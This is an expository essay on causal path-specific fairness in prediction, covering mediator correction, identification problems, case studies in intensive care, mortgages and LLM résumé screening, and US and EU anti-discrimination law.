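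New applicants are difficult to score because their marks come from the actual world, while the fitted model describes a different one. Nabi and Shpitser use only those features of a new person whose distribution is the same in both worlds, and average over the others. In the admissions example, this means averaging over both marks. Only their group then distinguishes applicants, so everyone in a group gets the same score. With more background features, less information is lost, but the method still ignores the information in a person's own mediators. Nabi and Shpitser consider this unavoidable because, they argue, using all the information as effectively as possible produces the discrimination.

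One test of the method used the COMPAS data from Florida to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The path through prior convictions was treated as fair and the direct effect of race as unfair. In the unconstrained model, a white defendant's odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if the defendant had been black with the same prior convictions. Restricting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

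Accuracy fell much more on the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser marked both the direct effect of sex and all its effects through marital status as unfair. The odds ratio along these paths was 3.16, and restricting it to the same range reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the model did not reduce accuracy, but it also did not remove the effect, since marital status was still in the model.

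*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) continues this line of work by constraining the effects along whichever paths one judges unfair.

### Correcting the mediators

Chiappa and Gillam keep the person's mediators and remove only the unfair part of them. Their procedure is the three-step counterfactual calculation with one change, which is that A is reset only on the unfair arrows:

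1. Infer the background variables from the person's features and group.
2. Set A to a baseline value on each unfair arrow, and leave it at its actual value on the others.
3. Recompute the affected mediators in the order of the graph, then make the prediction from the corrected values.

Take the applicant in group 1 with grades of 54 and a test mark of 50, whose background variables are U1 = −6 and U2 = −1. With group 0 as the baseline, only the arrow from A to grades changes:

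corrected M1 = 50 + 10·0 − 6 = 44

corrected M2 = 20 + 0.5·44 + 4·1 − 1 = 45

The score drops from 52 to 44.5, removing the 7.5 unfair points. The test mark needs correcting even though the arrow from A to the test is fair, because part of the mark came from the higher grades. The applicant in group 0 with the same marks keeps a score of 52. Had that applicant been in group 1, the marks would have been 64 and 59, which the procedure corrects to 54 and 54, giving a score of 54. The remaining difference of 2 points is the effect of the path through the test alone, which the university accepts.

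How well the correction works depends on how accurate the fitted equations are. If the true equation for grades contains a non-linear term that the fitted one lacks, that term ends up in the inferred background variable. The variable then differs systematically between groups and reintroduces the unfair information. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the residuals with hidden variables that a neural network infers from the data, and during training they penalize differences between groups in the distribution of these variables.

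The first test of this method used admissions data for 4,526 applicants to the University of California, Berkeley, with an artificial direct bias against women added. A predictor that used sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only the legitimate path through department was 67.9% accurate. The corrected predictor was 67.1% accurate, so most of its loss in accuracy came from removing the direct bias.

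On the Adult data, with the same unfair paths as Nabi and Shpitser, the corrected predictor's accuracy was 80.2% after 8,000 training steps and 79.4% after 15,000, compared with nearly 83% without correction and 72% for the constraint method. However, the result was not stable. Before the penalty took effect, the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women, and after 20,000 steps accuracy fell to 74%, which Chiappa and Gillam describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that standard, the constrained model was also no better than a dummy classifier.

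### What it takes to compute these effects from data

Both methods assume that the unfair effect can be worked out from the data and the graph. Nobody ever experiences the mixture Y(a, M(a')), so this requires assumptions. Under the standard ones, the natural direct effect is

Σ (E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a', m, c]) · p(m | a', c) · p(c),

where c stands for background features such as age and the sum runs over all values of m and c. To find the direct effect of group membership on the test, we compare the average test marks of applicants in the two groups who have the same grades, then average these differences using group 0's distribution of grades. The difference is 4 points at every grade, so the answer is 4.

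Both groups must have applicants at each grade the formula uses. In the earlier version of the example, grades were 45 or 55 in group 0 and 55 or 65 in group 1. The formula would need the average test mark of group 1 applicants with grades of 45, but there are none. A linear model would estimate that average by extrapolating.

There must also be no hidden common causes of group membership, the mediator and the outcome. Suppose that family support raises both grades and test marks, so that U2 is on average half of U1. An applicant in group 1 with the same grades as one in group 0 has a U1 that is 10 points lower, so on average their U2 is 5 points lower. Comparing people with equal grades now gives a direct effect of 4 − 5 = −1, although group membership really adds 4 points to the test mark. The total effect is still 9, so the indirect effect appears to be 10 instead of 5.

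The last assumption, cross-world independence, is that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a') among people with the same c. In the example, among applicants with the same c, the grades an applicant would have had in group 0 must not help predict the test mark they would get in group 1 with grades set to some fixed value. No experiment can check this, because the grades belong to a world where A = 0 and the test mark to a world where A = 1. Pearl explains that measuring a natural direct effect by experiment would mean testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. Loftus and colleagues note that many statisticians avoid cross-world quantities for such reasons, but argue that any non-trivial claim about fairness to an individual needs them.

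### The recanting witness

Even without hidden common causes, some effects cannot be computed. This happens when group membership affects a variable that affects the prediction along both a fair path and an unfair path. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness. The calculation requires the variable's group 1 value on one path and its group 0 value on the other, for the same person at the same time.

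Grades become a recanting witness in the admissions example if the university objects to the path through grades alone but accepts the path through grades and then the test. The problem doesn't arise if it considers all paths through grades unfair. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a graph with this structure and explains that the data do not in general determine the effects along these two paths separately, although they do determine the effect through the second mediator (here, the test) alone. Our linear example avoids this problem because a score that adds up the marks depends only on the average of each mark. The problem remains for a rule that combines the marks, such as one requiring a minimum mark in both.

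A small example shows what goes wrong. Group membership may affect whether a pupil attends a selective school (W), the school affects whether the pupil passes a test (Z), and a university admits those who attended a selective school and passed. Half the pupils in each group attend a selective school. Of these, 80% pass, compared with 20% of the others, so the university admits 40% of each group. We regard credit for the school itself (A → W → Ŷ) as unfair and credit for what pupils learned there (A → W → Z → Ŷ) as fair. Two models fit these figures:

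- In model 1, group membership has no effect on which school anyone attends.
- In model 2, everyone who attends a selective school as a member of one group would not have attended one as a member of the other.

To find the unfair effect, we give pupils the school they would have attended in group 1 but the test result they would have had in group 0. In model 1 this changes nothing, so the effect is zero. In model 2, pupils who would attend a selective school in group 1 would not have attended one in group 0, so only 20% of them pass. The admission rate drops to 0.5 · 0.2 = 10%, and the effect is −30 percentage points. The models give the same observed data and the same result for every experiment, including one that assigned pupils to groups at random. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that such a pair of models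 exists whenever there is a recanting witness, and extends the result to sets of variables linked by hidden common causes.

One response is to measure the combined effect along a larger set of paths, where the data do determine it. Nabi and Shpitser point out that limiting this combined effect limits discrimination only if all the paths push in the same direction. In model 2, a gain of 30 points through the test cancels a loss of 30 points through the school, so the combined effect is zero. Another response is to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed. Nabi and Shpitser reject this, arguing that fairness in a model known to be false gives no reason to expect fairness in reality.

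Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, instead change the definition by drawing new background variables for the altered path, independent of the person's own. Their quantity can always be computed, and in the school example it gives an admission rate of 0.5 · 0.5 = 25% under both models. But it pairs one pupil's school with another pupil's test result, so it no longer compares the same person in two worlds.

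### Bounds when the data do not decide

Wu and colleagues keep the original definition and calculate the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. The method works because a variable with a few possible values can respond to its causes in only a limited number of ways. In the school example, pupils fall into four types: those who would attend a selective school in either group, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1.

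Let t be the share of people who would attend the school whichever group they were in. Since half of each group attends, t can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If school and test have no hidden common cause, the admission rate under the mixture is 0.8·t + 0.2·(0.5 − t), and subtracting the actual rate of 0.4 gives an effect of 0.6·t − 0.3. The unfair effect therefore lies between −30 percentage points and zero, and the two models give these extreme values.

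For larger graphs, Wu and colleagues define such response types for every variable and treat the share of each combination as an unknown. Both the observed frequencies and the effect are linear in these shares, so a linear programme can find the lowest and highest values of the effect that match the data. These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, and the method allows for hidden common causes. The predictor is fair if the whole interval between the bounds lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether it is fair. The number of response types grows exponentially with the number of causes, which limits the size of problem the method can handle.

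In the first experiment, on simulated data with a hidden common cause, the true effects for four kinds of people ranged from −0.09 to 0.15. The bounds contained all of them, but a typical interval ran from −0.45 to 0.55. All four intervals were exactly 1 wide. Knowing only the actual acceptance rate and letting the counterfactual rate be anything from 0 to 1 would give the same width, so the data provided no information about the counterfactual rate.

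Without hidden common causes, the bounds were much more useful. For a path-specific effect with a true value of 0.179, an earlier method gave an interval from −0.261 to 0.266, while the newer method gave 0.177 to 0.184. The newer interval lies entirely above the threshold τ = 0.1, which establishes unfairness. The paper also reports bounds on the total effect for eight groups of people in the Adult data, defined by age, education and marital status. At the same threshold, the predictor is unfair to four groups and fair to one, and the bounds are too wide to decide the other three.

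### Oxygen readings in intensive care

Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a patient's oxygen may be dangerously low while the device shows an acceptable value. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much this error affects the use of invasive ventilation. They used 37,222 intensive care admissions from eICU, a database covering hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston.

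Zhang and colleagues use a graph with the same two-mediator structure as the admissions example. Race affects a first set of mediators, the laboratory results and vital signs after hospital admission. Race and this first set both affect a second set: the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from a blood sample, and the difference between them. Age, sex and health before admission are background features. They wanted to estimate the effect that runs from race directly to the oxygen measurements and then to the decision. This effect corresponds to the path through the test alone in the admissions example, so the first set of mediators is not a recanting witness.

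They compared the expected outcome for black patients with the expected outcome if their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients with the same other measurements. Their estimator combines predictions of the outcome with weights that make one group resemble the other. Its bias depends on products of the errors in the predictions and the weights, so the bias is small when both are reasonably accurate.

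| Effect through oxygen measurements, black relative to white patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation (hours) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect is negligible for whether patients received ventilation, but not for how long they stayed on it. In both databases, ventilation was also notably longer for black patients when the oximeter read 90–95% and the true level was 10 to 20 points lower, which is when one would expect a difference if the device were responsible. Leaving out the first set of mediators, as some earlier work did, exaggerated the effects and sometimes reversed their sign.

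The 95% confidence intervals in the table account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the graph. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would be impossible to identify if the two sets of mediators had a hidden common cause. The second set also includes the patient's true oxygen level, so the estimates mix the device's error with real differences in health.

### Mortgage decisions in New York

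*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to 89,465 applications for conventional home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0% of black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The mediators are debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income, and credit score.

Rajamanickam estimates interventional effects, which use randomly drawn finances instead of an applicant's own counterfactual finances. For the direct effect, Rajamanickam draws finances from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods and compares the expected rejection rates for black and white applicants with those finances. On a sample of 30,000 applications, the total effect was 7.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 were direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) and 6.1 indirect (4.1 to 8.0). Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 points of the indirect effect to the debt ratio, 1.6 to credit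 score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the loan-to-value ratio.

The paper presents the 1.9 points as a lower bound on direct discrimination, valid even if hidden factors such as inherited wealth affect both finances and rejection. The proof does not support this, because it equates the rejection rate among applicants who happen to have certain finances with the rate that would result from giving applicants those finances. The two rates differ when there is a hidden common cause, and the paper's graph contains one. The same kind of bias made a true direct effect of 4 appear as −1 in the family support example, so the real direct effect here could be larger or smaller than 1.9 points.

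The mortgage data do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for rejection for the others. The credit score, which is supposed to be a mediator, is therefore partly a product of the decision it is meant to explain. This makes the division between direct and indirect effects even less reliable.

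## Which mediators may carry a group difference into a decision

Before measuring a path-specific effect, an analyst must judge which paths are unfair. Much of the argument about that judgement goes back to admissions figures from 1973.

### The Berkeley admissions data

In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to 101 graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley. About 44.2% of the 8,442 men got in, compared with 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Two years later, the statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes within departments (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments with low acceptance rates. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

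Textbooks often reproduce the figures for the six largest departments, which cover the same 4,526 applicants that Chiappa and Gillam used in their experiment:

| Department | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
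| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Half of the men applied to departments A and B, but only 7% of the women did. If the women had applied to the same departments but faced the men's acceptance rate in each, 30.2% of them would have been admitted, compared with the 30.4% who were. The natural direct effect of sex is therefore close to zero, and almost all of the 14-point gap runs through the choice of department. Bhadane and colleagues warn that such an average can be zero when some departments favour men and others favour women. Some of this cancelling occurs here, since department A accepted a much larger share of women than of men.

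Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated, and attributed the gap to biases in the wider society. On this view, choice of department is an allowed mediator, because applicants decide where to apply and a committee can only choose among its applicants. One could also argue that it is forbidden, because teachers may have steered girls away from mathematics, or a department may have had a reputation for treating women badly. The university also decides how many places to fund in each subject, so it is partly responsible for the low acceptance rates in subjects popular with women. The data record only sex, department and decision, so they are not enough to settle this.

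In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal raised the problem that department choice and admission could have hidden common causes. For example, if women applied to a competitive department only when they were exceptionally well qualified, equal acceptance rates there would conceal discrimination.

Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden causes. For each department, the test compares the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted with the same share for women, and takes the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two larger shares. If sex has no direct effect on the decision, each person would either be admitted to a given department on applying or be rejected, whichever sex they were. The two shares then come from groups that cannot overlap, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The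 largest sum among the six departments is only 0.32, so the figures are compatible with no direct discrimination. But the test is weak here, because when applicants are spread over many departments, the sum will rarely come near 1 even if there is discrimination.

### Resolving variables, proxies and business necessity

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) introduced the term resolving variable for what we call an allowed mediator, a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if any path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the skeptic viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it.

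Suppose the university in the admissions example accepts the entrance test as a resolving variable but not grades. The path from group membership through grades to the admissions score is then unresolved, and the university can remove it by scoring applicants on the test alone. However, group membership raises the test mark by 9 points, 5 of which come from higher grades, and accepting the test as a resolving variable allows those 5 points to affect the score too. Judging each path separately would avoid this, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider that tedious in practice and think labels on variables cover most cases.

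They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which allows every path except those that run through a proxy. A proxy in their sense is an observable variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence the prediction. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if

P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p')) for all values p and p'.

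Suppose a lender wants to use income but treats an index of neighbourhood wealth as a proxy, and each point on the index raises income by half a unit. The lender has to use the index to cancel its effect, by scoring applicants on income minus half the index. Leaving the index out is not enough, because income still reflects it. Any group difference in income that arises in some other way remains in the score, and the benevolent viewpoint accepts it.

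Nobody can check for unresolved discrimination from data alone, even if everyone agrees which variables are resolving. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal graphs that generate identical data, although the most accurate predictor has unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, apply the legal term business necessity to causal paths. A developer decides whether each path may carry a group difference. Allowing no paths leads to demographic parity, while allowing all of them leads to predictive parity, which requires that the outcome not depend on group among people with the same prediction. No predictor can satisfy both criteria unless the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim regard the criteria as the ends of a spectrum, on which the choice of allowed paths determines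 where a predictor should be.

An analysis needs to separate mediators that a decision-maker would judge differently. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) reports an effect of race of 5.3 percentage points in the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida, running through juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge combined. A court that accepts prior offences but not juvenile offences as grounds for a prediction cannot use that figure until someone splits it by mediator.

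### The case for allowing some mediators

Counterfactual fairness in its full form lets no mediator carry a group difference into a decision. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that fairness does not require blocking every mediator. Suppose a government department issues driving licences based on accident rates predicted from people's driving ability. Severe visual impairment is a protected attribute because it is a disability, and it reduces driving ability. An impaired applicant would have received a different prediction without the impairment, so the prediction violates counterfactual fairness, yet it seems fair.

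Beigang proposes a weaker condition, causal relevance fairness. The protected attribute may affect the prediction, but by no more than it affects the outcome itself:

α_Ŷ ≤ α_Y,

where α is the difference between a person's actual and counterfactual probabilities. If the impairment raises someone's true risk of an accident from 2% to 10%, it may raise the predicted risk by up to 8 percentage points. When the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the condition coincides with counterfactual fairness.

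Beigang expects the two criteria to agree in most notorious cases of discrimination, including the use of race to predict reoffending. As evidence that race does not cause crime, he points out that differences in crime rates disappear when one controls for socioeconomic factors. But if race affects those factors, they are mediators, and controlling for them shows at most that race has no direct effect on crime. The α in his formula is a total effect, so it includes any influence of race through poverty, and his criterion would let a prediction reproduce that influence.

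The objection to allowed mediators is that they can carry past discrimination into a new decision. Poor eyesight makes driving harder in any society, but group differences in schooling or income may result from how other people have treated the group. In the admissions example, allowing grades as a mediator means that group 1's 10-point advantage in grades adds 7.5 points to its score. If 6 of the 10 points exist because the authorities underfunded the schools that group 0 attended, then 4.5 of the 7.5 points result from that injustice.

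One could add school funding to the graph as a mediator between group and grades and forbid only the paths through it. This requires data on funding and shifts the dispute to whether the funding was unjust. Even people who agree that it was unjust may disagree about whether a university should make up for a wrong that others committed. Bickel and his co-authors cleared the Berkeley committees while attributing the gap to society, which assumes that a committee is responsible only for its own decisions.

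### Four tests for a mediator

These arguments suggest four tests:

- Relevance: does the mediator help to predict what the decision is about?
- Choice: does it reflect what the person has decided to do?
- Origin: did the group difference in it arise without injustice?
- Alternatives: is there no other measure that works as well and differs less between groups?

The test of choice draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination, which Beigang adopts. On this account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own life. A landlord fails to do this by ignoring an applicant's steady job and good references and judging the applicant by religion instead. The table gives one plausible set of answers for four common mediators.

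| Mediator | Relevance | Choice | Origin | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Strong for university admission | Partly, through effort | Doubtful where schools are unequal | Rank within the applicant's own school |
| Test score | Strong if it predicts later results | Partly, but coaching costs money | Doubtful for the same reason | A test for which coaching helps less |
| Postcode | Weak, except for local risks such as floods | Limited by rents and past segregation | Often unjust | Measuring directly what the postcode stands in for |
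| Income | Strong for loans, weak for admission | Partly, through career | Doubtful where employers discriminate | A record of paying rent on time |

None of the four clearly passes every test, so the outcome depends on which tests count most. People can be refused a driving licence for visual impairment, which nobody chooses, so a mediator need not be a matter of choice to be acceptable. Relevance alone is not enough, since a postcode may predict loan defaults precisely because of past segregation.

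*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions publish their causal graph and allowed paths before they use a model. Otherwise a lender accused of sex discrimination can choose a convenient explanation afterwards. Auditors would then calculate how many decisions differ when a change of group acts only through the forbidden paths. In the study, two experts drew graphs separately and agreed less about which arrows were admissible than about which existed (0.74 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

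They tried the audit on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. With direct discrimination built into the data, 43% of decisions changed in the audit. When they deleted the discriminatory arrow from the published graph, the figure fell to 1.2%, so an institution can hide discrimination by publishing a graph without that arrow. Another scenario, which is meant to represent discrimination by proxy, includes a penalty for applicants over 55. In their equations gender does not affect age, so there is no path from gender through age for the audit to detect, and the 38.6% they report for this scenario is hard to interpret.

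### The legal standards

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect effects.

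*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarises the three traditional stages of a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. This requirement may exclude more women than men, so it is lawful only if business necessity justifies it.

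At the first stage, a common rule of thumb is to flag any group whose selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. It would have flagged women in the overall Berkeley figures, since their acceptance rate was 78% of the men's. The rule applies regardless of how the disparity arose, which is left to the later stages.

The ban on disparate treatment also limits the remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so an American employer could not lawfully use a correction like the one that made the admissions score counterfactually fair.

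EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is irrelevant, as in the traditional American approach. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. This normally includes showing that no milder measure would have worked, whereas in the United States the plaintiff must identify an alternative.

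The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to location in a Bulgarian case in 2015. An electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this could be indirect discrimination, even without an ethnic motive, if less burdensome measures would have protected the network. A lender that relies on postcodes would similarly have to answer whether a less burdensome method would serve its purpose.

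US federal agencies have sharply reduced their enforcement of disparate impact law since April 2025, when President Trump directed them to give it low priority (Executive Order 14281). In February 2026 the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether the existing interpretation was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on 9 June that it was not, and that disparate impact liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

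The opinion also lowers the standard for business necessity. According to Knappenberger, a practice would only need to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related by default. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would be equally effective. In causal terms, the opinion would allow most mediators unless someone could show they were arbitrary.

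In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports it has collected since 1966, which are one of the sources it has used to find disparities (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). By August the Federal Trade Commission had also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency had voted to withdraw its guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. Criminal records are a mediator that differs considerably between racial groups.

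Title VII itself has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. A private plaintiff can therefore rely on the older standard to sue an employer even when the federal agency is lenient.

### Reproducing the influence of allowed paths

Most path-specific criteria require forbidden paths to have no effect on the prediction, but don't limit the effect along allowed paths. Suppose, for example, that a university predicts students' final marks, which equal half their school grades plus 3 points for members of group 1, whom the examiners favour. The university allows the path through grades and forbids the one through the examiners' bias. Group 1's grades are 10 points higher on average, so its actual final marks are 8 points higher on average,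 with 5 points coming through grades and 3 from the bias.

The university leaves group membership out and predicts final marks from grades by linear regression. Under the earlier distribution, with two groups of equal size and a background variable U1 of either +5 or −5, the regression gives each point of grades a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5, because high grades also indicate membership of group 1. The predictions differ by 6.5 points between the groups. Leaving out group membership removes the forbidden path, but half of the examiners' bias still enters the predictions through the larger weight on grades.

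Plečko and Bareinboim rule this out. For a prediction to be fair, they require the protected attribute to have the same effect on it as on the real outcome along each allowed path. In the example, the weight on grades would have to stay at 0.5.

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, extend the idea to continuous attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of values is impractical. They use derivatives, which measure how much one variable changes in response to a small change in another. Multiplying the derivatives along a forbidden path must give zero. Along an allowed path, each derivative must match the one in the real process. If W is an allowed cause of the outcome Y, this means

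∂Ŷ/∂w = ∂E[Y | parents of Y]/∂w.

It is not always possible to satisfy both conditions. When the direct path from A is the forbidden one, Edström and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists only if

∂²E[Y | parents of Y]/∂w∂a = 0,

which means that the influence of W must not depend on A. If a point of grades were worth 0.5 final marks in one group and 0.6 in the other, no predictor that ignored group membership could reproduce both.

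Their method, fair tuning, first trains a neural network without constraints. It then continues training with one penalty for any influence along forbidden paths and another for departing from the first network's influence along allowed paths. In a simulation where the effects added up, a method with only the first penalty cut the allowed influences from 1 to around 0.5. Strengthening both penalties together improved the predictor on both conditions. In another simulation, where the variables multiplied each other, improving the predictor on one condition made it worse on the other, as the theorem implies.

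On the COMPAS data, they forbade direct effects of race, sex and age on predicted reoffending and allowed effects through prior offences and the severity of the charge. Fair tuning kept the allowed influences much closer to the unconstrained network's than the other methods did. Its accuracy was similar, but it left slightly more influence along the forbidden paths. The true influences are unknown, so this comparison cannot show that the method reproduces them. Requiring a predictor to preserve allowed influences also makes the choice of allowed mediators more important. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, prior offences partly reflect that policing, and the predictor would have to carry the resulting difference into its predictions.

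Even a prediction that reproduces allowed influences exactly can lead to decisions that exaggerate them. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. If it now hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women. The same can happen along an allowed path. Suppose 50% of women and 60% of men have a doctorate, which raises the chance of being hired from 10% to 60%. The resulting hiring gap is 5 percentage points, but with a cutoff at 50% the company hires exactly those with doctorates, and the gap grows to 10. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish weak business necessity, which covers only the difference already present in the outcome, from strong business necessity, which also covers what the cutoff adds.

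### Qualifications and proxies in résumé screening

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied the distinction between allowed mediators and proxies to language models that score job applicants. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with sex, race and age roughly as they do in reality. They treated education and years of experience as business necessities, and name and state as proxies. Each model scored résumés from 0 to 100 for how well they suited the job.

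The size of each effect can depend on which kind of mediator changes first, so Yu and colleagues calculate each effect under both orders and take the average. The two averaged effects add up to the total indirect effect.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on images of résumés with and without a photograph. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Combining the models with the occupations, the formats and two protected attributes (sex and race) gave 120 cases:

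| Pattern of significant effects | Cases |
|---|---|
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| A direct effect, although the résumé did not state sex or race and had no photo | 49 of 80 |

An audit of average scores alone would have missed the six cases in which the effects cancelled out. It also could not have separated the cases driven by qualifications from those driven by proxies, and an employer could defend only the cases driven by qualifications as a business necessity. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

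The 49 direct effects need more caution. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the attribute from names or education, but an inference from a name is an effect through the name, which they classify as a proxy. The résumés contained nothing else that depended on sex or race, so the true direct effect should be close to zero. Yu and colleagues grouped names into broad categories before estimating the effects, which may be part of the explanation because it could leave some of a name's influence unaccounted for. There are also few men and women with the same first name to compare. These problems don't undermine the finding that the models respond to demographic cues, but they make the division between direct effects and effects through proxies less reliable.

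Yu and colleagues note that the variables could be sorted differently, and that whether a path is fair is a normative question. For example, a home state could be a legitimate consideration for a job that requires a local licence.

### Whether race and sex can be separated from their effects

So far the dispute has been about which effects of race or sex are acceptable. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to treating group differences as effects of race or sex at all. Kohler-Hausmann made this argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), and she and Hu extended it to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020).

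Kohler-Hausmann and Hu criticize an assumption called modularity, which holds that one can change one equation in a structural causal model and leave the others intact. Drawing an arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex exists independently of such choices and causes them. It also implies that one could change the connection without changing sex itself. They argue that many of these supposed effects partly constitute sex as a social category. A rough comparison is a chess pawn, which is partly defined by how it moves. A piece that moved like a rook would not be a pawn, so moving one square forward is not an effect of being a pawn.

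If they are right, the natural direct effect at Berkeley depends on an incoherent counterfactual, in which a woman becomes a man but keeps everything that made her choices those of a woman in 1973. Their objection also applies to ordinary counterfactual fairness, which requires group membership to be separate from the mediators it changes. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu propose asking directly what a group's social position consists of and whether it is wrong to treat people in that position in a certain way. Answering these questions requires a moral argument, which a causal graph cannot replace.

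One reply is to study things that people can change. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend intervening on proxies such as names, because interventions on race or sex are hard to conceive and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial. A researcher can send an employer two résumés that differ only in the name and see whether the responses differ, without needing a theory of race. However, calling a difference racial discrimination requires an account of what the name conveys, which brings back the question of what race is.

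The protected attribute can also be defined more narrowly. If A means only the sex recorded at birth, then schooling and choice of department, which come later, cannot be part of it. This makes the causal questions clearer, but an employer who discriminates is reacting to a social category and its associations rather than to a birth record. The narrow variable may therefore miss some of what makes the treatment wrong.

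Backtracking counterfactuals change the background conditions and leave the equations alone, so they do not switch group membership in isolation. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates the difference with a factory where one signal stops two production lines. If somebody had overridden the signal on the first line, the second line would still have stopped. In the backtracking version, the first line keeps running because there was no signal, so the second keeps running too.

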